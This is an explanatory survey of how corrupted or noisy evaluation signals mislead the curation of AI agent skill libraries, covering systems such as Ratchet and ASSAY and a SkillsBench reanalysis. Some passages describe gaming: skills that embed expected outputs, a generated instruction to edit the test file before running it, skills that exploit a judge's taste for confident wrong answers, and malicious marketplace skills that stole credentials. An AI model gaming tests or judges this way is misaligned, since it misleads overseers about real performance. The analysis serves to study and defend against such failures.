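# Goodhart failures in measurement-driven curation: keeping and removing items on a corrupted signal

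## How an agent decides what to keep, and how its evidence goes wrong

In measurement-driven curation, recorded results determine which pieces of stored knowledge an AI agent keeps. An agent here is a large language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training, usually stay fixed between tasks, so anything the agent carries over from one task to the next must be kept in a store outside the model. These stores grow with use, and some of what enters them is useless or harmful, so a person or a program has to decide what to add, keep and remove. When the results behind those decisions are wrong, the agent keeps items that harm its work and deletes items that help it.

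Much of the recent work concerns skills. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill as a reusable module that packages a procedure with the conditions under which it applies, a rule for when to stop, and an interface for the agent to call it. Many skills are plain text, such as a page of instructions on handling dates in a particular programming language. When a suitable task comes up, the system places this text in the model's context (the text the model reads before it answers). Memories, a second kind of item, record what happened in earlier tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that reuse records of their own past work as examples, so an error in one record can pass into later tasks.

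Developers also curate training examples. When they train a model further on an agent's own successful attempts, they use each attempt's score to decide whether to include it in the training set. A mistake here is harder to undo, because deleting the example after training doesn't change the model's weights. An agent's library is the set of items, of whatever kind, that it currently keeps.

### The curation loop

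*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs in rounds, with one language model with fixed weights filling every role under different prompts. For each task, a router picks one of the active skills, or none. A solver attempts the task with any chosen skill in its context. A grader scores the attempt as pass or fail, and the system logs the task, the skill and the result. A critic then reads the failed attempts from the training tasks and labels what went wrong in each. Once three or more failures share a pattern, a synthesizer writes a new skill meant to prevent it, and the skill joins the library.

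In the last step, a curator uses the log to score every skill as successes minus failures, divided by trials. It retires any skill with at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower. The library is also capped at 50 active skills, and when a new skill would exceed the cap, the curator retires the lowest scorer. Retirement changes a status flag, which hides the skill from the router. The system keeps the skill and its log in case the skill deserves to be restored.

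A set of tests can grade an agent's work on programming tasks. Many other tasks, such as writing a summary, replying to a customer or doing a piece of research, have no such check, so another language model usually has to score them. Here, "judge" means anything that scores an attempt as pass or fail, whether it is a test suite, a model or a person.

The same loop applies to items other than skills. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Library Drift*, a shorter account of the same system, that stored rules, workflow memories and records of past episodes face the same difficulty, since they all accumulate across tasks unless something removes them.

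### Two rules for removal

A pass-rate rule removes an item when its reported pass rate falls below a fixed threshold. The rule needs only the log of the agent's ordinary work, but choosing the threshold is much harder. The curator in *Ratchet* removes a skill when its successes minus its failures, divided by its trials, is at most −0.10. If q is the share of recorded trials that are passes, this quantity equals 2q − 1, so the skill is removed when q ≤ 0.45. The system in *SkillMentor* (2026) evicts a skill only when fewer than 5% of the tasks for which the agent retrieved it end in success. It would keep a skill that succeeds one time in five, while the *Ratchet* curator would remove it.

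The alternative is a gain rule. The agent attempts tasks with and without the item, subtracts the unaided score from the aided score to get the gain, and removes the item if the gain is too small. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists published rules that define "too small" differently, including below zero in one system, zero or less in another, and within 0.10 of zero on either side in a third. The comparison requires extra runs because ordinary work produces only the aided scores.

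Some systems use both gain and pass rate. *SkillMentor* admits a new skill only if the agent improves by more than 0.5 when it retries the failed task with that skill, and later evicts skills based on their pass rate. *Ratchet* combines the two measures less deliberately. It offers a proof that the library cannot drag performance far below the level the model reaches with no skills, and the proof defines a skill's contribution as a gain. The curator, however, scores a skill as 2q − 1, where q is its judged pass rate. Even with a perfect judge, the two quantities agree only when the pass rates with and without the skill add up to 1.

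Suppose an agent has a library of 100 skills and removes every skill whose reported pass rate is below 0.45. A skill's true pass rate, p, is the share of attempts that actually succeed when the agent uses it, and q is the rate the judge reports. We assume for now that the model would pass 45% of the same tasks without help. A skill is then harmful if p is below the threshold and useful if p is above it, so an agent that knew p would never keep a harmful skill or remove a useful one.

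A curator that knows only q can mistakenly keep a harmful skill (p below 0.45) or delete a good one (p above 0.45). *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey that covers memory management, notes both mistakes in stores that run on fixed rules, which may discard rare but critical memories and keep frequent ones of little value. Further results may reveal that a kept skill is harmful, but a deleted skill produces no more results.

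### Four faults in the evidence

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that every loop of this kind assumes a reliable metric already exists, but many applications have none. There are four distinct reasons why the reported rate q can differ from what the curator needs to know.

Chance is the most familiar source of error. Suppose all 100 skills are good, with p = 0.55, and the agent keeps only those that pass at least nine of 20 trials. Each skill has about a 13% chance of falling short, so the agent can expect to delete about 13 good skills by chance. A harmful skill with p = 0.35 has about a 24% chance of passing nine or more trials and being kept. With 100 trials per skill, both risks are below 3%.

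Systematic judge error does not shrink in this way. If a judge recognises every success but also passes 30% of failed attempts, a skill with p = 0.25 gets a reported rate of 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.475, and the agent keeps it. More trials only bring q closer to 0.475. A judge that is too strict causes the opposite mistake. If it fails a quarter of successful attempts and makes no other error, a good skill with p = 0.55 gets a reported rate of about 0.41, and the agent deletes it. False passes do more hidden damage to retirement, which depends on seeing skills fail. *The Blind Curator* (2026) argues that a biased judge can disable retirement altogether without any visible sign.

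In other cases the judge makes no mistakes and the trials are plentiful, but the pass rate with the skill is the wrong quantity to measure. Suppose the model's unaided pass rate differs from skill to skill instead of always being 45%. One skill serves easy tasks, which the model passes 95% of the time on its own and 80% of the time with the skill. The reported rate of 80% is accurate and far above the threshold, so the agent keeps the skill even though it lowers the pass rate by 15 points. Another skill serves hard tasks and raises the pass rate from 10% to 40%, but the agent deletes it because 40% is below the threshold.

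The *Ratchet* rule could produce that second mistake on the difficult programming problems used in the paper. The model passed about 26% of them without skills, so a skill that raised the pass rate on its tasks from 26% to 40% would score −0.20 and become a candidate for retirement.

Switching to a gain rule removes this error but introduces another. Wang and colleagues stress that the gain is near zero both when the model no longer needs the skill and when the model fails with or without it. These cases call for different actions, because the skill is redundant for that model in the first, but in the second it needs repair or may be useful to a different model. Some measures are even further from the goal. Nous Research, an AI developer, documents an agent whose curator moves skills from active to stale to archived according to how long they have gone unused. Disuse is easy to record accurately,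 but the least used skill in a library may be among the most valuable, such as a procedure for closing the yearly accounts.

The remaining fault is tampering. Let ε, the corrupted share, be the fraction of evaluations whose recorded result an adversary can choose, and set it at 0.10. Suppose a harmful skill passes 38 of 100 trials. If the adversary rewrites ten of its failures as passes, its recorded pass rate rises to 0.48 and the skill stays. An adversary who wants a competitor's good skill removed can turn ten passes into failures, lowering its rate from 0.52 to 0.42. Tampering differs from judge error because the adversary chooses which results to falsify and can pick those that will change a decision. Changing ten results would not alter the decision for a skill at 0.80 or 0.10, so a sensible adversary makes all the changes to skills near the threshold.

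Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace for agent skills and stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The campaign did not alter scores, but attackers would have an obvious reason to do so if curators kept or removed skills based on their scores.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

All four faults are in the evidence before anyone acts on it. A separate literature covers what happens afterward. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is liable to break down once policymakers rely on it "for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law as the later, looser claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

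*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that produce this kind of collapse. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so the regulator chooses a threshold c and permits only states where M is at least c. The removal rule has the same form, where M is the reported pass rate, c is 0.45, and G is whatever good the skill really does.

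*Regressional* Goodhart arises because selecting for a high M selects partly for G and partly for the difference between them. In the simplest case, M is G plus random noise. If 100 skills each have a true pass rate of 0.50 and get 20 trials, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will score 0.75 or better. If an agent promotes the top scorer, its pass rate will fall back towards 0.50 in later trials. Selecting on a noisy measure still helps on average if the skills differ at all, but the selected skills tend to be worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, points to the standard remedy, a Bayesian estimate that pulls each score towards typical values. This can correct the overestimate without improving the choice, since the estimate uses no new information.

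*Extremal* Goodhart appears when selection reaches a range where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Suppose a fixed set of tests scores coding skills. Between reported rates of 0.30 and 0.80, a higher rate may well mean a better skill, but a skill can reach 1.00 because it contains the expected outputs and teaches the agent to reproduce them. Such skills will seldom affect a rule that removes only the worst, but they may fill nearly every place when a rule keeps the best five of several thousand. Demski and Garrabrant warn that weak selection gives little or no advance sign of this failure.

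In *causal* Goodhart, the curator's own intervention breaks the link between a skill's score and its quality. An agent might notice that skills with a worked example at the top pass more often, when the real reason is that careful runs tend to produce both a sound procedure and a worked example. Adding examples to every skill will not make the procedures sound. The agent could also raise a weak skill's reported pass rate directly, by routing only easy tasks to it. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that selection by threshold is enough to produce the regressional and extremal forms, while the causal form requires someone to change the system. Strictly, then, an agent is exposed to the causal form if it rewrites its skills or reroutes its tasks in response to the scores, but not if it only removes skills.

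In *adversarial* Goodhart, another party with its own goals knows or guesses the proxy and exploits it. A marketplace author who learns that the judge favors a confident tone can write a skill that produces confident wrong answers, and the curator will promote it. The other party need not be a person or come from outside the system. Demski and Garrabrant observe that any sufficiently rich search space contains some elements that implement adversarial strategies. For example, a library that writes its own skills could generate an instruction to edit the test file before running it, which would score very well although nobody intended it. They also suggest that as optimization grows stronger, the mechanisms appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial.

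In several cases, the mechanisms do not pair one-to-one with the four faults. Chance error leads to regressional Goodhart, but so does a stable mismatch between proxy and goal, however precisely the agent measures the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of choosing basketball players by height, where measuring the players again would not fix the mismatch. A measure of the wrong quantity can therefore produce the regressional, extremal or causal form, depending on how hard the agent selects and whether it intervenes.

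Judge error is the most awkward case, because it can cause a serious curation failure with none of the four mechanisms at work. With the lenient judge above, which passes 30% of all failures, a skill with true rate p has a measured rate of q = 0.30 + 0.70p. Because this relation is a rising straight line, the skills keep their ranking, q and p correlate perfectly apart from chance, and no amount of selection breaks the relation. The agent nevertheless keeps every skill whose true rate is above roughly 0.21, because that is now enough to reach the threshold of 0.45. Selection begins to favour skills that fool the judge only when the judge is more lenient towards some skills than others, and the regressional and extremal forms then appear.

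Tampering and adversarial Goodhart also overlap only in part. The author with the confident tone never alters a record. The judge really did pass those attempts, so under the fourfold division of faults this is judge error, which the author has learned to exploit. Securing the log therefore prevents tampering but not this kind of exploitation.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that these mechanisms often occur together and that the categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models trained to score other models' answers, treats the causal form as a generalization of the regressional one and expects the two to look alike in its experiments. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to an earlier version of the list, doubts that the regressional form belongs there, because the law suggests "unexpected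 things going wrong" and some loss from an imperfect measure is expected. This objection arguably has limited force for curation, since the agent loses a good skill whether the error that deleted it was predictable or surprising.

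## The case for letting measured outcomes decide

The case for letting recorded results decide what an agent keeps is strong despite these faults, because the usual alternative is to ask a language model whether its own notes are any good. A note can be clear and true and still lower the pass rate, for instance by making the agent carry out checks that the task doesn't need. Detecting this requires comparing results from many tasks with and without the note, since the harm isn't visible from reading it.

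Zhang and colleagues begin *Library Drift* with a benchmark on which skills written by language models added nothing to the pass rate, while human-curated skills added 16.2 percentage points. They blame the gap on unchecked accumulation. They define drift as the point where the agent's expected pass rate with the library falls below its rate with no skills. The agent writes skills from its failures but never tests whether they help, so marginal skills pile up, though each may seem reasonable on its own. The router picks skills by their similarity to the task, and near-duplicates and outdated entries start to crowd out the useful ones. A bad skill misleads the solver without producing an error message, and the extra failures seem to come from hard tasks.

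To test their remedy, the researchers took 378 short Python tasks from a benchmark called MBPP+, discarded about 273 that Claude Opus 4.7 solved in all five preliminary runs, and drew 100 from the rest. The agent learned from 60 of these, and the other 40 were used only to measure progress. With the full *Ratchet* loop running, the pass rate on the 40 rose from 0.258 at the start to an average of 0.584 over the last ten of 100 rounds, averaged over three runs. In a control, the agent still wrote skills but the router never passed one to the solver, and the pass rate changed by only 0.002, so the improvement came from the skills and not from repetition.

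How much of the gain came from curation is less clear. No version of the experiment turns off both retirement and the cap on library size, so the claim that unchecked growth does harm is untested here. Raising the cap from 50 skills to 100 barely changed the average gain (0.317 against 0.328), although single runs with the higher cap ranged from 0.172 to 0.440. Other parts of the loop mattered more. The gain fell to 0.187 without a standing guide on how to write skills, and to 0.077 when the router always used the closest search match instead of letting a model decline to use any skill. This last result is evidence against replacing model judgement altogether, since removing a model's judgement about when to use a skill eliminated about three quarters of the gain.

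Song and Wei (2026) provide separate evidence that large libraries hinder agents. They compared agents that had only the skills a task needed with agents that had larger libraries, and the average pass rate across 38 pairings of task and model dropped as the library grew. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, a frame-extraction skill's description resembled the request more closely than the right skill's did, and the agent chose the wrong skill in all 26 runs. Deleting the frame-extraction skill would fix that task but might break another that needs it.

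*Library Drift* also reports a case in which measurement did harm. In one version, the curator could retire a skill after 20 trials instead of 100, and it retired any skill that scored zero or less instead of −0.10 or less. It retired 51 skills and ended with two. The pass rate fell in all three runs (by 0.005, 0.027 and 0.025), an average of 0.019. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to too little evidence. They calculate that a score from 20 trials can differ from its true value by 0.44, compared with 0.20 for 100 trials.

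The fall is less than one task in 40, so the main harm was the 0.328 gain that the agent missed. The explanation is also incomplete, because this version changed two settings at once. This score can count against a useful skill on hard tasks, and the stricter threshold makes that worse because it would remove even a skill that raised the pass rate from 26% to 48%, however many trials it had. The experiment shows that a badly set rule can empty a library, but not how much of the loss was due to chance.

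### Why presence is not responsibility

The *Ratchet* curator scores a skill by the runs in which it appeared. Even a rule that compares pass rates with and without the skill can go wrong if both rates come from the agent's ordinary log, because the router decides which tasks get the skill. Suppose a skill lowers the pass rate by ten points on every task. The router uses it only on easy tasks, which the model passes 90% of the time without it, and leaves it out of an equal number of hard tasks, which the model passes 30% of the time. The log shows a pass rate of 80% with the skill and 30% without it, an apparent gain of 50 points. If a coin toss had decided when to include the skill, the runs with it would average 50% and the runs without it 60%, showing the true ten-point loss.

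In *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether two methods could detect bad skills planted in a library. One agent searched a long conversation and another answered questions about it. The starting library contained two helpful skills, three harmful ones and an irrelevant one. MASkills, an earlier method, credits skills from each run separately. After its first update, it had given positive credit to two of the three harmful skills.

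One of these told the answering agent to reply "not mentioned" unless the evidence contained the answer word for word. Its credit in MASkills rose from 0.04 to 0.09 to 0.12 over three rounds. Ma and colleagues think it received credit for successes where it was present but did not contribute.

Their own method, GRSE, runs each question four times with the same library and asks a language model to compare the four runs. It gave the correct sign to all five helpful and harmful skills and deleted the word-for-word rule in the third round. The team's score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 60.6 to 66.9, close to the 66.7 it gets with only the helpful skills. With MASkills, the score fell to 58.4.

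This is a small test, with one run per method, and guessing would get all five signs right one time in 32. GRSE also doesn't randomise anything. Every skill stays in the library for all four runs, and the credit is still a language model's judgement, though one based on comparing successes with failures. The test supports the need for a comparison, but it gives no direct evidence that hiding skills at random is the best way to make one.

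### How ASSAY scores a skill

ASSAY, a curation system published in June 2026, hides skills at random. It starts from a library that another system has built. In the main AppWorld experiments, a language model had made every decision about that library's contents. ASSAY's developers accept that a model is good at writing skills from experience, but they argue that deciding whether a skill helps is a separate job that requires evidence from many tasks.

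The system runs 15 development tasks under 12 random masks. A mask is a selection of skills to leave visible, and each skill has a 40% chance of being in it, whatever happens to the others. With a library of 103 skills, a typical run therefore uses about 41. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the score of skill j on task i is a difference in means:

C(j, i) = average result on task i with skill j visible − average result on task i with skill j hidden

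The other skills vary in the same way in both groups, so their effects cancel on average. The design also needs fewer runs, because each run provides evidence about every skill. Twelve masks on 15 tasks make 180 runs. Removing one skill at a time from a library of 103 would take 1,560 runs, including those with the full library, and would give only one result for each combination of skill and task. However, ASSAY measures a skill's effect when about 60% of the library is missing. If skills crowd each other out, as Song and Wei's results suggest, the effect in a full library could be different.

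ASSAY then edits the library using these scores.

- **Split.** If a skill's highest and lowest scores across the tasks differ by at least 0.40, it becomes a candidate for splitting, up to a maximum of 15 candidates. A language model rewrites it as two skills with different conditions for use, and the system accepts them only if no development task gets worse.
- **Retire.** The system averages a skill's scores over all the tasks and retires it if the average lies within 0.10 of zero. This rule targets skills that do nothing. A skill with an average of −0.20 lies outside the band and stays.
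- **Merge.** The system combines near-duplicates, with a similarity cut-off of 0.85.

One split concerned a skill instructing the agent to read every page of results an app returns. This is good advice when the agent is comparing products, but it wastes steps when the agent already knows which item to buy. Under the rewritten pair, the agent should read every page in the first case and go straight to the item in the second.

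The last step, per-task masking, runs each time a new task arrives. ASSAY finds the eight development tasks whose descriptions are most similar to the new task's and averages each skill's scores on them, giving closer tasks more weight. For that task only, it hides any skill whose average is below −0.10, but it always leaves at least 30 skills visible. Masking is how the system deals with the harmful skills that the retirement rule keeps.

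The developers use an example to show why they don't rely on one score per skill. One skill was an instruction for the agent to check that names in payment notes matched its contacts before requesting money. Its average score was −0.03, so it looked harmless and useless. But it scored +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, because names were ambiguous there, and −0.67 on single-app tasks. It would therefore be a mistake either to keep the skill everywhere or to delete it everywhere.

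### What it gained

The developers tested ASSAY on two benchmarks. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated apps for tasks such as shopping, payments and messaging. In the retail part of τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer while following a shop's rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for the six models with full results on both benchmarks. The AppWorld figures are for its harder set of 417 tasks.

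| Model | AppWorld, no skills | AppWorld, ASSAY | τ-bench, no skills | τ-bench, ASSAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 52.5 | 66.4 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.1 | 85.4 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.4 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.0 | 69.3 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 54.9 | 65.2 | 73.9 |

These columns compare ASSAY with having no skills, so they mix the value of the library with the value of curating it. For two models, the developers also report results with the original library, before ASSAY changed it. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 47.0% with no skills to 63.1% with that library and 69.3% after ASSAY, so most of its gain came before any measurement. GPT-5.1 fell from 52.5% to 49.9% with the original library, then rose to 66.4% after ASSAY. The GPT-5.1 result is the best evidence in the paper for measurement over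 opinion, because a language model had approved every skill in the library that made the agent worse.

The τ-bench results are weaker. GPT-4.1 improved by 5.9 points, which is only about seven of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks. Two of the models didn't improve. The developers suggest that strong models have less to learn from skills in their context, and that skills learned from writing code carry over only partly to customer service.

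An ablation on GPT-5.1 adds ASSAY's parts one at a time, using AppWorld's easier set of 168 tasks. The bare agent completed 61.9% of tasks. Adding five fixed templates for general procedures, such as logging in to an app, raised this to 67.9%. ASSAY exempts the templates from measurement, so this 6.0-point gain is not evidence for measurement. Splitting, retiring and merging together added 2.0 points, or about three tasks. Per-task masking added 7.5 points, just under half of the total gain and nearly four fifths of the part that depends on measured scores. Performance fell by 4.7 points when the developers reversed the masking to hide the skills with the best predicted effects, so masking does more than shorten the text the model has to read.

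GPT-5.1's figures are inconsistent, however. On the harder AppWorld set, the developers report completion rates of 88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3% for the three levels of difficulty, which cannot average to 66.4%. On the easier set, they split the tasks into quarters by similarity to the development tasks, and the bare agent's results across those quarters average 65.5%, not 61.9%. If the higher baseline is right, the full system gained about 12 points instead of 15.5, and the templates account for only 2.4. The contribution of masking is unaffected, since it is calculated without the baseline.

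If this ablation is representative, measured results are much more useful for deciding when to use a skill than for deciding which skills to delete. A curator that only deletes would gain at most 2.0 points, because that figure also includes the effects of splitting and merging. The developers draw the same conclusion. Masking is also safer when the score is doubtful, because a skill wrongly hidden from one task is still available for the next.

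### How precise the scores are

A pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n results has a variance of at most 1/(4n). A skill's score on one task is the difference between two such averages, and their variances add. With 12 masks and a 40% chance of inclusion, about 4.8 runs have the skill and 7.2 don't:

variance of C(j, i) ≤ 1/(4 × 4.8) + 1/(4 × 7.2) ≈ 0.087

The standard deviation, or typical size of the error, is the square root of this, about 0.29. One score is therefore weak evidence about one skill on one task. The developers calculate that 12 masks would detect a true effect of 0.30 only 38.5% of the time. Using 50 masks would raise this to 98% but require 750 runs.

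The retirement rule uses the average over 15 tasks, which is steadier. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.29/√15, or about 0.075. ASSAY retires a skill that truly raises the pass rate by 0.15 if its measured average falls below 0.10. That cutoff is two thirds of a standard deviation below the true value, so this happens about 25% of the time. A skill that has no effect has about an 18% chance of landing outside the band and staying.

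Treating the 15 results as independent is optimistic, because in the formula that Wang and colleagues give for ASSAY's scores, every task uses the same masks. An unlucky set of masks therefore affects all 15 results together. Twelve masks are also too few to separate the effects of 103 skills. In a library of that size, on average about 25 pairs of skills will match in at least 11 of the 12 masks, both visible or both hidden. If one skill in such a pair is harmful, the other will look harmful too. Randomisation prevents this bias on average over all the masks that might have been drawn, but ASSAY has to use the 12 that it drew.

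Other evidence suggests the errors are smaller than the worst case. The bound of 0.29 assumes the agent passes half its attempts. For a task it passes 90% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.18. The developers count 100 skills inside the retirement band in GPT-5.1's library, which started with 103. If no skill had any average effect and the error were 0.075, only about 84 would fall inside the band. In this library, the error is therefore probably below 0.075, and few skills can have had an average effect as large as +0.15.

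The same count shows how little the average can distinguish. ASSAY doesn't delete all 100 of these skills. During testing it hides an average of 5.5 skills per task, which the developers put at 5.3% of the library, so about a hundred must remain. ASSAY marks a skill for splitting when its measured effect varies widely between tasks, but with 12 masks almost any skill will appear to vary that much. The developers estimate that a skill with the same effect on every task would reach the 0.40 threshold nearly 100% of the time. Over 90% of GPT-5.1's skills exceed the threshold, but this is therefore no evidence that those skills help on some tasks and hurt on others. The developers acknowledge this and rely on the results of masking instead.

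### Why stable decisions can still be wrong

To address noise, the developers check how stable their decisions are. They draw 12 masks with replacement from the original 12, recompute every decision, and repeat this 1,000 times. Of 287 decisions to hide a skill from a task, 97.2% still had a median score below the threshold of −0.10. Of the 100 skills inside the retirement band, 88% stayed there in at least 80% of the repetitions. When Wang and colleagues discuss ASSAY, they cite the 88% figure for retirement, which doesn't conflict with the 97.2% figure for masking.

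These figures are less reassuring than they look because resampling reuses the same runs. The recomputed scores cluster around the original score whether or not it was right. If a harmless skill scored −0.20 through bad luck, its median in the repetitions would be close to −0.20, and the decision to hide it would count as stable.

Another of the developers' statistics has the same weakness. They report that, among the most variable skills, scores kept their sign about 70% of the time, and they compare this with a chance level of 50%. But if the figure is the share of resamples whose sign matches the original score's, pure noise would produce about 75%. Only 4.2% of the masking decisions pass a stricter test, which requires the whole 95% interval to lie below the threshold.

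A better defence of ASSAY is that it improved results on tasks that were not used to score the skills. If the scores were only noise, hiding skills based on them should not have raised GPT-5.1's completion rate by 7.5 points, and hiding the opposite ones should not have lowered it. Noisy scores can be useful in aggregate even when most individual decisions are uncertain. But this evidence supports masking, while the evidence for permanent retirement is a 2.0-point gain from retirement, splitting and merging combined. Wang and colleagues' audit of the retirement rule found that it also removes skills for tasks the model fails with or without them.

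Neither kind of evidence can reveal a fault that affects every run. If the judge gives higher scores to a confident tone, a skill that teaches the agent to sound confident will score well under every mask, including fresh ones, and its score will be stable under resampling. If the same judge scores the held-out tasks, they will show an improvement too. Random masks can establish that the skill raised the score, but whether a higher score means better work depends on the judge. ASSAY avoids most of this problem because programs check the results in AppWorld and τ-bench.

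## The case that chance error is the main problem

A curator that deletes a skill after it fails two of three trials may be reacting to bad luck. On one view, most mistakes in measurement-driven curation are of this kind, because few items do serious harm and many apparent harms and gains come from acting on too few trials. If so, the remedy would be to run more trials and to check each decision on held-out trials that weren't used to make it.

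A model can solve different problems on two identical runs. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave 200 maths problems twice to the same model, set to pick its most likely next word at every step. It solved nine problems only on the first pass and six only on the second. If someone had added a skill between the two passes, the skill would have appeared to break nine problems and fix six. The main cause was that the server handled many requests at once. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 in 200 to four. When Xu and colleagues judged each problem by its solve rate over 128 attempts, only one appeared to change.

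### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean is the tendency of top scorers to fall towards the average in later trials, and of low scorers to rise towards it. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008) warn in *Regression toward the mean* that people are likely to mistake it for a treatment effect in studies without a control group.

Suppose the true effects G of the items in a library follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the true spread. The curator sees only a score M = G + Z, where Z is a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e, independent of G. Let w be the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences:

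w = s² / (s² + e²)

Now define R = (G − μ) − w(M − μ), the part of G that the score leaves unexplained. Its covariance with M is s² − w(s² + e²), which is zero. Because G and Z are independent and normal, zero covariance makes R independent of M, so R averages zero at every value of M. Therefore:

expected G, given M = μ + w(M − μ)

With a true spread of 0.05 and noise of 0.10, w is 0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2. An item that measures 0.20 above average has an expected true effect only 0.04 above average. The standard deviation around that estimate is about 0.045, so the item has a 19% chance of being worse than average. Noise of 0.10 is typical for a pass rate near one half after 25 trials. After 100 trials, the noise falls to 0.05 and w rises to 0.5, so an item with the same score has an expected true effect 0.10 above average.

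The library's average also matters for deletion. Suppose the average skill raises the pass rate by 0.05, and one skill measures −0.15. That is 0.20 below average, so its expected effect is 0.05 − 0.04 = +0.01. A gain rule with its cutoff at zero would delete this skill, although keeping it is slightly better in expectation. If the curator instead rewrites the skill and the rewrite changes nothing, the next score will still be about 0.16 higher on average, so the rewrite will look like a success.

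Shrinking the scores in this way can change their order when items have had different numbers of trials. A skill that scores 0.20 below average after 25 trials has an expected shortfall of 0.04, while one that scores 0.12 below average after 100 trials has an expected shortfall of 0.06. The second skill is therefore the better candidate for deletion, even though its measured score is higher.

To apply the formula, the curator needs an estimate of w. *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of methods in health research, describes corrections that base the shrinkage on the correlation between a first measurement and a later one. A curator could do the same by scoring every item twice on separate trials. If the two sets of scores are equally noisy, their correlation estimates w.

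*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the same formula and proves that it also holds approximately for other kinds of error if the error stays within a narrow range. Under this formula, a higher score always means a higher expected effect. This can fail when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are fairly common.

In this example, the best of 16 items can be expected to score about 0.20 above average, so a score that high isn't exceptional. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied the problem in runs where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of test items. With 16 test items, the winning rewrite's real advantage over the average rewrite in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. By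 the end of a run, the score on those 16 items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on held-out items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

### The SkillsBench reanalysis

The SkillsBench benchmark runs coding agents on 87 tasks with and without human-written skills. In its published results, skills raise the average pass rate by 16.6 percentage points but lower the pass rate on 13 tasks. Other researchers have since used such differences to decide which skills to remove or withhold. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, asked whether the losses are real.

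The analysis covers 7,554 public trials, grouped into 1,421 cells. A cell is one task attempted by one configuration (a model and the software that runs it as an agent), both with and without skills. No cell has more than three trials per condition, and 219 have only one trial in at least one condition. On average, skills raised the score from about 30% to 49%, a gain of 18.7 points. The score went up in 547 cells, stayed the same in 705 and went down in 169.

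In 823 cells every trial without skills failed, so a loss was impossible. In another 259 every trial without skills passed, so a single failure among three trials with skills would count as a 33-point loss.

Zhang and Long calculated how many losses luck would produce by considering every way of reassigning the labels "with skill" and "without skill" to the trials in each cell. This simulates a world in which skills have no effect. On average, 327.7 cells showed a loss (95% range 302 to 353) and 332.5 showed a gain. The real data contain only about half as many losses.

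This comparison shows that a count of losses is not evidence of harm, but it doesn't rule out real harm among the 169 losses. Most skills in the benchmark help, and their real gains leave fewer losses than pure noise would produce. A mixture of many helpful skills and a few harmful ones would produce the same pattern, as Zhang and Long acknowledge.

Three trials per condition are too few to reliably distinguish skills that help from skills that hurt when the effects are modest. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its attempts without a skill, and a curator deletes every skill that appears to lower the pass rate in three trials with it and three without. The curator would delete about 25% of the skills that raise the true pass rate to 60%, and only about 44% of those that lower it to 40%.

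Combining the cells for each task gives a stronger test. For each of the 83 tasks with usable data, the researchers shuffled the labels 100,000 times and compared the real average gain with the gains from the shuffled labels. They set the significance threshold so that at most about 10% of flagged tasks should be false alarms. Twenty-six tasks showed a significant gain and none showed a significant loss. Seventeen tasks had a negative average gain, but even for the most extreme of them, chance alone would produce a difference that large 15% of the time.

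The exam-scheduling task had the worst average result, a loss of 13.6 points across 11 cells. Only three of those cells went down, while one went up and seven didn't change. In another task, grouping annotations of clouds on Mars, skills raised scores by 38.1 points in one batch of runs and lowered them by 28.2 in a later batch that used the same skill files. Chance may not explain all of that reversal, because the later batch mostly used different agent software and stronger models.

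The most direct test of regression to the mean used the 1,202 cells with at least two trials per condition. Zhang and Long held out one random trial from each condition, used the rest to select cells with an apparent loss, and then checked those cells on the held-out trials. They repeated this 2,000 times. The selected cells averaged −56.2 points on the trials used to select them and −9.9 on the held-out trials. Cells selected because the model did well without skills rebounded similarly, from −16.1 points to −0.5.

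Some of the gains also need correcting for a reason other than chance, which more trials would not fix. In three tasks, the skill included a rule that the grader enforced but the task's instructions left out. One task asked for the distance between an earthquake and a plate boundary, and the grader accepted only answers based on a particular map projection, which the skill specified. Skills raised scores on these three tasks by an average of 74.6 points. Excluding these tasks lowers the overall gain from 18.7 to 16.1 points.

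### A gate that works only in replay

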